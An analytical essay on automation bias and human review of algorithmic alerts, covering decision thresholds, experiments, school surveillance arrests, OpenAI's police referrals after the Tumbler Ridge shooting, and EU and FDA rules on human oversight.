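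The formula assumes that acting on a true alert prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a share *e* of the harm on average, the formula should use *e* × C_M instead of C_M. At a ratio of 200, an action that prevents half the harm has a threshold of 1/101, or 0.99 per cent, so the school should no longer take it.

### Whose costs count

The person who decides whether to act on an alert seldom bears all the harm from a mistake. Suppose a needless call to the police does 1 unit of harm to a principal, mostly in lost time and embarrassment, and 9 units to the student. Suppose also that missing a real threat does 200 units of harm, and that the principal feels all of it because she would blame herself and probably lose her job. If she weighs only the harm to herself, she will call the police whenever the chance that a threat is real exceeds 1/201, or 0.5 per cent. Including the harm to the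 student raises that threshold to 10/210, or 4.8 per cent. If the chance that each alert is real falls between the two thresholds, she will call the police about all of them when she should call about none.

Over the year, her policy spares her 18,000 units of harm from missed threats and causes her 9,999, so she has acted rationally. But it also causes the students 89,991 units of harm, which leaves them much worse off.

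A reviewer might also act on alerts too seldom. If nobody would find out that she had ignored an alert, a miss might harm her less than it harms the victims, so she would have too little incentive to act.

An advisory label can change her estimate of the probability that an alert is true, but it doesn't change her threshold for calling the police. Suppose she thought half the alerts were true, then read and believed a label saying that fewer than one in 100 were. Her estimate would fall from 50 to 0.9 per cent, but she would still call the police because her threshold is 0.5 per cent. To change what she does, the label would have to bring her estimate below that threshold or change the consequences of her decision, for example because her superiors would demand an explanation if she called the police over an alert marked as unreliable.

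A review can do more because it produces new evidence, but the evidence has to be strong enough. Suppose there are 111 false alerts for each true one, and the reviewer considers a miss 200 times as bad as acting on a false alert. She should reject an alert only if the evidence raises the odds against a threat to at least 200 to 1, so it must be at least 1.8 times as common among false alerts as among true ones. Finding that the flagged sentence comes from a short story would probably be enough. If she considered a miss 10,000 times as bad, the evidence would have to be 90 times as common among false alerts, and a short story might not be enough, since a student planning an attack could also write one.

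Legal liability can lower the threshold further when the alert leaves a record. Suppose a radiologist regards a missed tumour as 50 times as bad for her as an unnecessary follow-up scan. She would then order the scan when the risk of a tumour is above about 2 per cent. If she expects a jury to judge her twice as harshly for missing a tumour that the software had flagged, the ratio becomes 100 and her threshold for flagged patients falls to about 1 per cent. She would then order scans for patients with a risk between 1 and 2 per cent only if the software had flagged them. Requiring her to confirm or reject each alert personally could strengthen this effect, because it would record her name with every rejection.

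### A preference for doing something

People may also prefer acting to doing nothing, regardless of who or what advises them. Students in the flight simulator who followed a wrong instruction to press a button might have trusted the aid too much or preferred to act.

Skitka used two written scenarios to separate these explanations. In one, 69 students imagined driving home late at night in a car with an on-board computer. For half of them, the computer displayed a warning that the engine was overheating and an instruction to stop, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges indicated overheating but the computer showed no fault. Each student chose 18 times between pulling over and driving on, in either a safe or a dangerous neighbourhood, as the stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied.

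The students tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should stop, rather than favouring the computer over the gauges. In a safe neighbourhood, they often did so even when that source was the less reliable one. In a dangerous neighbourhood, where stopping was also risky, they showed no preference for stopping.

In the other scenario, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor. The computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the core was overheating, and an emergency shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of people for hours. Students shut the reactor down about 68 per cent of the time when the computer indicated overheating and 69 per cent when the gauges did (converted from average scores of 0.36 and −0.38 on a scale from −1, always following the gauges, to +1, always following the computer). They preferred to shut it down even when there was no danger to health,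 but the preference was stronger when failing to act might release radiation.

Skitka calls this an action bias because some students acted on the less reliable source, but doing so can be the right decision. Suppose the computer is right 80 per cent of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90 per cent of the time and show nothing wrong. If the prior probability of overheating was 50 per cent and the two sources err independently, the probability that the core is overheating is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31 per cent. Shutting down is then the better choice if a release of radiation is more than 2.25 times as bad as a power cut, which it surely is. Real reactors overheat far less often, so the true probability would be much lower, but the students had no base rate to work with.

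The preference is harder to defend in the version without a health hazard, and the students made their choices on paper. Still, the results fit the action threshold quite well, since students acted more readily when acting was safe or inaction was dangerous. The results also weaken Skitka's conclusion that students in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they had not looked at the gauges. Pressing an unnecessary button carried no penalty, so some of those students may have looked at the gauges and pressed it anyway.

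### Having to answer for a decision

People who must explain a decision have more reason to check the evidence first. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 by requiring people to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulator. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that these participants made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall.

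The benefit depended on what people were accountable for. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier paper by the same group, found significantly less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance. Being accountable for something else might not help. For example, a reviewer judged only on how many alerts she clears each day has a reason to check less.

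The results with professional pilots were weaker. In another simulator experiment, making some pilots accountable for how they used the automation had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because pilots already know that their own and their passengers' lives depend on their decisions. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may just be more likely to say they feel accountable.

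When the pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to remember signs of trouble that had never appeared. This is a problem for organisations that ask reviewers to write down their reasons. A detective who confirms a false face match may sincerely recall that the suspect fitted the witness's description, which is another reason for him to write down the description before reviewing the match.

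In his 2019 master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Adam Wilkins found only two earlier experiments on accountability with automated systems and noted that nobody knew how long the effect of accountability lasts. In his own experiment, 40 people played a game in which they could share resources with an AI partner. The half who expected an interview about their decisions shared more, which raised the partner's score and lowered their own. Perhaps they chose what they expected to be easiest to defend, which does not always give the best result.

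A ten-month forecasting tournament with more than 1,000 people provides some evidence about longer periods. Forecasters who were held accountable for their results became more accurate than those who were held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters eventually learn whether each prediction was right. A reviewer of school messages learns of a missed threat only if something terrible happens, and she may never learn that a student she reported was harmless.

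If her superiors judge her only on the outcomes they hear about, they will mostly blame her for misses. That raises C_M but not C_F, so it makes sense for her to confirm more alerts, both true and false. Accountability can make people more accurate only if they also have to answer for false alarms, as simulator participants did when they followed a wrong instruction. The stakes probably matter too, since neither a small accuracy bonus for checking emissions figures nor a reminder of responsibility in the recruitment experiment made much difference.

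### Duties to report

Some laws remove the responder's discretion. According to Joe Wilkins's Futurism article *AI Surveillance Systems Are Causing a Staggering Number of Wrongful Arrests*, which relays reporting by the Milwaukee Independent, schools in Florida and Tennessee must inform the police when a student hints at violence in any form. The action threshold is then effectively zero, because a teacher must report a message even if she is almost certain it is a joke. Her review therefore no longer protects the student from a report.

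An eighth-grade girl in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her about her "Mexican" complexion, replied online, "On Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Police arrested and interrogated her, and she was strip-searched and spent the night in jail. Her mother blames software that flags words regardless of context. But the officers could have read the rest of the conversation, and a school's duty to report a message does not require the police to jail the student who wrote it.

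In Polk County, Florida, monitoring software from Gaggle flagged about 500 students over four years. Police arrested at least 72 of them or had them taken to hospital against their will under the Baker Act, a state law on involuntary psychiatric examination. That is about 14 per cent of those flagged. The total may include students who were in real danger of harming themselves, so these were not necessarily all mistakes. But an involuntary examination can also do harm. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says many children remember it as traumatic rather than helpful.

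In Lawrence, Kansas, school officials judged almost two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts to be non-issues. Anne Costello, a school board member, defended the monitoring at a 2024 meeting, saying, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good." The threshold formula describes that trade, which is worth making only if the monitoring prevents enough harm. The article found little evidence that such software reduces violence in American schools. If it prevents very little, even an extremely high C_M cannot justify many false alarms.

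Too much reporting can also lead the police to find fewer threats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a police unit has time to investigate 500 reports a year. Schools send it their 500 most worrying messages, of which 50 are real threats, and the unit finds all 50. The state then introduces heavy penalties for failing to report a threat, and schools send 5,000 messages, of which 60 are real threats. If the police cannot tell which reports are the most serious, they investigate 500 at random and find about six threats, roughly 44 fewer than before.

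No school can solve this alone. If a school went back to reporting only its most worrying messages, it would risk the penalty, and the other schools would still send the police more reports than they could handle. A bank faces the same choice if the authorities fine it for every criminal payment it fails to report but never for reporting an honest one.

Schools could grade their reports by urgency so that the police knew where to start. But if schools were also penalized for giving a real threat a low grade, they would soon mark everything urgent. Lowering the penalty, or making schools bear some of the cost of needless reports, would reduce the incentive to over-report.

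### When AI companies call the police

Companies that run chatbots now make similar decisions about their users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes the procedure used by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. When software detects that a user may be planning to harm others, it flags the conversation and a person reviews it. If the reviewer finds an imminent threat, the company can report the user to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people also discuss violence in fiction, history and politics, so the company's reviewers have much the same problem as the reviewer of school messages.

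In June 2025, OpenAI's system flagged an account in which Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager, had described scenes of gun violence. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI has confirmed it considered a referral but found no "credible or imminent planning". OpenAI banned the account instead.

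On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Two were members of her family and six were at the local secondary school. She then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack.

The company referred users only when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It told reporters that it avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). These harms from a false alarm fall mainly on the user, whom the school principal in the example did not consider.

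OpenAI has not published the conversations, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the reviewers misjudged the risk or the company had set its threshold too high. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. In that case, a more careful review under the same rule would have reached the same conclusion.

A referral might not have prevented the attack either. Police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. But a referral might have given them a reason to see those visits differently.

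OpenAI says it had relaxed the rule before the shooting. Its vice-president Ann O'Leary wrote to Canadian ministers later in February that the company had changed its criteria "several months ago", according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The new criteria allow for the possibility that a dangerous user never mentions a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would refer the account to police if it discovered it today. OpenAI did not answer the broadcaster's questions about exactly when the change took effect.

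If the change did come months before the attack, OpenAI had a rule that covered Van Rootselaar's account but had not applied it to accounts it had already dealt with. She also got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police named her.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to review earlier cases under the new criteria and report any that met them. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Such a review could also test the criteria. In many of the old cases, enough time has passed for the police to know whether the person went on to hurt anyone, so OpenAI could learn how many harmless users the new criteria would have reported for each dangerous one.

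Mental health and behavioural professionals now also help OpenAI review difficult cases, and the company has promised direct contacts with Canadian police, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. These professionals may be better at distinguishing a troubled writer from a dangerous one, which would raise the share of referrals that are justified at any threshold. Looser criteria alone produce more referrals, both justified and unjustified.

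### The pressure to report more

Missing a threat has become a greater legal risk for OpenAI since the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Victims' families had sued the company in California by July, according to Digital Journal's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026). British Columbia sued in September over the company's failure to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). In October, eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT helps users plan mass shootings.

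None of these cases would make the company pay for reporting someone harmless. A user whom the police visit over fiction might complain, but that is unlikely to cost OpenAI as much as a lawsuit over eight deaths. Unless something offsets this difference, the company has good reason to keep lowering its threshold for reporting users.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warns that rushing to require disclosures carries significant risks, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. He sees little difference between reporting chatbot conversations and having Google monitor people's email. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, says mandatory reporting would add to existing concerns about how much sensitive information these companies hold. Their objection concerns a harm that the formula can easily leave out. If people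 expect a chatbot to report them, some who are troubled but harmless may stop confiding in it, and a count of mistaken police visits would not include them.

Solomon, on the other side, said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". The strength of this argument depends partly on numbers that nobody outside the company has. Suppose that in a year its reviewers see 10,000 accounts as alarming as Van Rootselaar's, and that one of these users will commit a massacre. If a police visit always prevented the massacre, referring all 10,000 users would be worthwhile if a massacre is more than 9,999 times as bad as a mistaken visit. Many people would say that it is. But if a visit prevented the massacre only one time in ten, a massacre would have to be about 100,000 times as bad as a mistaken visit, and the case for referring everyone would be much weaker.

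Actions that do less harm to a harmless user can have lower thresholds. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give more guarded answers when a user's recent chats show warning signs, and that it could end conversations fixated on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company is also working to apply the stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. A novelist who gets a vague answer about rifles is harmed much less than one the police visit. These measures may also prevent less harm, since a determined user can look elsewhere, as Van Rootselaar's second account suggests.

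In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It gave no breakdown and, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, no baseline. Without earlier figures, readers cannot tell whether the new criteria led to more referrals. They also cannot tell how many referrals were justified, which would require knowing what the police found. The company plans to begin publishing regular reports in early 2027, which would be far more useful if they included the number of conversations that the software flagged and the number that reviewers rejected.

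OpenAI reports far more users over child sexual abuse than over violence. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house, in the first half of 2026. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a violent conversation is at most evidence of what someone may do later, so the difference does not show that OpenAI is too reluctant to report violence.

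A better detector can ease the trade-off between false alerts and misses. In November, OpenAI released software that identifies images of child sexual abuse. In early tests it flagged 48 per cent fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Each alert was therefore about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to be true. A company that made the same improvement for violent conversations could report fewer harmless people without missing more dangerous ones, however it weighed one against the other.

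## What laws require of advice and human review

The reporting laws in Florida and Tennessee take away a school's discretion over an alert. Other laws are meant to help people use their discretion well, either by requiring companies to help them judge a system's output or by regulating software less strictly if people can judge its output. All of these laws rest on assumptions about how people treat advice.

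### Awareness and two-person confirmation

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies the system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

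These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Skitka's briefing on automation bias comes closest to testing the awareness duty experimentally, and its benefit was modest and uncertain. In the Berlin experiments, practice with an aid that missed faults helped people catch its next miss much more than a warning did. Providers would therefore probably achieve more by supplying practice cases than by only describing the bias.

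Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will settle for a description of automation bias. They argue that this should not be enough, because the Article requires effective oversight. They add that the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. If a provider supplies an excellent lesson on automation bias but a school district gives one tired reviewer 10,089 alerts to clear in a fortnight, the provider may have done its duty, but the reviewer will still miss a lot. Another part of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a similar duty into it.

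Either duty would be hard to enforce, because a single bad decision rarely proves that the reviewer was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. That would catch a reviewer who confirms an alert every two seconds, but probably not much else. The emissions and Berlin experiments showed that people can take their time, or open every reading they need, and still get the answer wrong. Planting alerts with known answers would provide better evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight scheme experimentally could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers to find it too expensive to require everywhere.

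Testing also requires a right answer to compare decisions with. It is much easier to establish whether a student was holding a gun than whether a shortlist is fair. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the provider of recruitment software treats a shortlist as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of another's. The software picks four of ten men and three of ten women, a ratio of 75 per cent. A recruiter who accepts the list may be deferring to the software, or she may reasonably think that a difference of one person means little.

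Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, so a provider might try to comply by encouraging people to doubt the system. If people then rejected correct and incorrect outputs equally often, they would rely on the system less, but the measure would fail as a safeguard. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to letting machines decide. That preference is more defensible when the risk is a wrongful arrest than when it is untreated sepsis.

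The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two can come from the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator. The rule does not cover systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

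The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt its police, even though a false match that leads to an arrest can do especially serious harm.

A second person helps only if the two people make different mistakes. In the face-matching experiments, people working alone shared the software's mistake on 26 per cent of the pairs it got wrong. If two people's mistakes were unrelated, both would share the software's mistake on about 7 per cent (0.26 × 0.26). If everyone made mistakes on the same pairs, the figure would stay at 26 per cent. Requiring two confirmations also loses more correct matches. If each person independently rejected 10 per cent of correct matches, at least one of them would reject 19 per cent.

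A second crew member made no significant difference in Skitka's simulator, but those crews worked together. The Act's word "separately" suggests a more independent check, though the Article leaves open whether the second person may see the first one's verdict. The Article also requires two people rather than two kinds of evidence, so two officers could satisfy it by comparing the same photographs, without checking the suspect's height. Detroit's requirement for independent evidence addresses this problem more directly.

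None of these duties apply if the provider itself decides that a system for a listed use poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. One ground for this decision is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the awareness duty applies only to high-risk systems. A provider that relies on human review to qualify for the exemption therefore has no duty under Article 14 to help the reviewer resist automation bias. They propose requiring providers to check their safeguards against this bias before claiming the exemption.

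### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on consent. An organisation might hope to avoid the Article by calling the machine's output advice and having an employee make the decision.

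The Court of Justice of the European Union limited that option in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, but lenders decide whether to grant the loans. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when making that choice. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this applies even if the lender's employee has real power to decide otherwise.

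The court's test fits the evidence better than a test based on labels, because it depends on what people do with the advice. But reliance is difficult to measure. Suppose a loan officer sees 100 applications with low scores and refuses 98. If she would have refused 95 of them without seeing the scores, the scores may have changed as few as three decisions. If she would have refused only 40, they changed at least 58. The bank would record 98 refusals in both cases. It could tell them apart by having officers judge a random sample of applications before seeing the scores.

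Drawing strongly on a score is also different from over-relying on it, because Article 22 protects people from having machines decide about them, whether or not the machines are accurate. If a lender closely follows an excellent score, the score still counts as an automated decision, even though it deserves that weight. A lender who gives a worthless score even a little weight is over-relying on it but may fall outside the Article.

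Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an organisation could train its staff to recognise automation bias, fulfil its oversight duties under the AI Act, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if those staff base their decisions on the system's output.

### Medical software that clinicians can check

In the United States, human review can exempt software from regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

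1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations.
4. It is intended to let her review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes non-binding guidance on how it interprets these criteria, which tells companies which products it intends to regulate. In September 2022 it took a strict view based partly on automation bias, arguing that people are more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than to choose uncritically from a list (FDA, 2022). It relaxed that view in January 2026 without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the FDA commissioner as wanting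 to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The current text, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), was issued on 29 January to remove a reference to urgent decisions that an update earlier that month had left in.

| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation bias** | Discussed under criterion 3, and also affects criterion 4 | Discussed under criterion 4 only |
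| **Single recommendation** | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| **Risk scores** | Fail criterion 3 | Some longer-term scores benefit from the same leniency |
| **Urgent alerts** | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4, and usually 3 as well because they give a specific output |

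The change makes little difference to urgent alerts. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device. *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022), a presentation by two FDA officials, had already listed time-critical alarms among the outputs that fail criterion 3. The new guidance is lenient toward software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

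The FDA reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision has too little time to consider other information, which increases automation bias. The evidence that time pressure increases the bias is mixed, as the pathologists' results showed. The rule makes sense even if the bias stays the same, because nobody can independently review advice without time to do so. Regulating an alarm does not give the clinician more time, but it allows the FDA to demand evidence about the alarm itself.

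The FDA's leniency towards single recommendations is harder to assess. The 2022 guidance accepted ranked lists, but fingerprint examiners' mistakes with top-ranked prints suggest that a list does not eliminate over-reliance. The new condition, that only one option be appropriate, is also weak because software may present a mistaken recommendation as that option. The new guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

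Both versions rest on the idea that a clinician who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely primarily on it. The FDA's standard examples of software that can be exempt include drug-interaction warnings. The medical students in Lyell's experiment could check similar warnings in a linked drug reference, yet followed most of the false ones. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of the advice. Such a test would be much more informative if it included wrong advice and measured how often clinicians followed it.

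In its 2026 guidance, the FDA also asks for less detail about how the software works. Companies may summarise their general approach, and the agency wants them to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading users. That could help, because people check more when checking is easy. But a doctor who learns that an algorithm performed well in a large study still cannot tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient. The FDA is therefore right to keep recommending that software show relevant facts about the patient, including which data are missing. Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who specialise in FDA regulation, welcome the clearer disclosure rules but question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

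### Whether requiring review can do harm

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do more harm than good, because people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require, yet the rules make flawed systems seem safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, before the public approves it.

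The strength of this argument depends on whether the city would use the detector without the review. Suppose a detector would send the police to 1,000 innocent people a year, and reviewers stop 900 of those visits. If the city would have used the detector anyway, the review prevents 900 visits. But if the city bought the detector only because review was promised, the two together cause 100 visits to innocent people, and the detector must prevent enough harm to justify them.

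There is some evidence that review makes systems more acceptable. For example, the Swiss students preferred a model they could adjust, and the superintendent defended the gun detector after Kenwood. Neither case shows that an organisation adopted a system it would otherwise have rejected.

The evidence on blame is mixed. Kahn and colleagues quote the transport researcher David Zipper as saying that blaming road users for crashes "implies that nobody else could have prevented them". They add that when automated vehicles crash, people often blame the software instead. Public authorities reached the settlements over the wrongful arrests in Detroit and Woodbridge, and the Kenwood students are suing institutions as well as individuals. Green's concern could still be justified in cases that never reach a court, where an agency can quietly discipline a reviewer and keep the system.

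Defenders of human review can reply that it does more than catch errors. It also lets the person affected challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it, and it ensures that somebody is responsible for the outcome. Lawyers could question the Michigan examiner about her choice of Robert Williams and the lead detective about the identification of Gatlin, but they could not have questioned a similarity score.

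But people can contest a decision without a review before every action, by appealing to someone with the authority to reverse it. That person could consider evidence that the original reviewer never had, such as phone records. However, an appeal comes late, and Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, so a careful review before his arrest would have helped him far more than a fair hearing afterwards. A reviewer without the time or authority to say no provides neither a careful review nor a fair hearing, and mainly serves as someone to blame.

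Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between Green and his critics. Planted alerts could show whether reviewers catch errors. To test whether review legitimises bad systems, researchers could show officials the same detector with the same error rates, tell a randomly chosen group that a person would check its alerts, and ask all the officials whether they would buy it. Green's concern would be well founded if the promise of review made officials much more willing to buy the detector, even when they knew that reviewers caught almost nothing. Agencies could also record how often people who challenge a decision get it corrected, how long that takes, and whether a named reviewer makes correction more likely than an appeal alone. An audit of failures could compare what happened to the reviewer, the agency and the supplier.

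If reviewers caught few errors and challenges succeeded just as often without human review, the case for requiring it would rest on the value of having a person responsible for each decision. Some people think the state owes this to anyone it arrests, whatever the effect on error rates. Experiments can't settle whether they are right, but they can show how many wrongful arrests mandatory review prevents, and officials should not claim a higher number.
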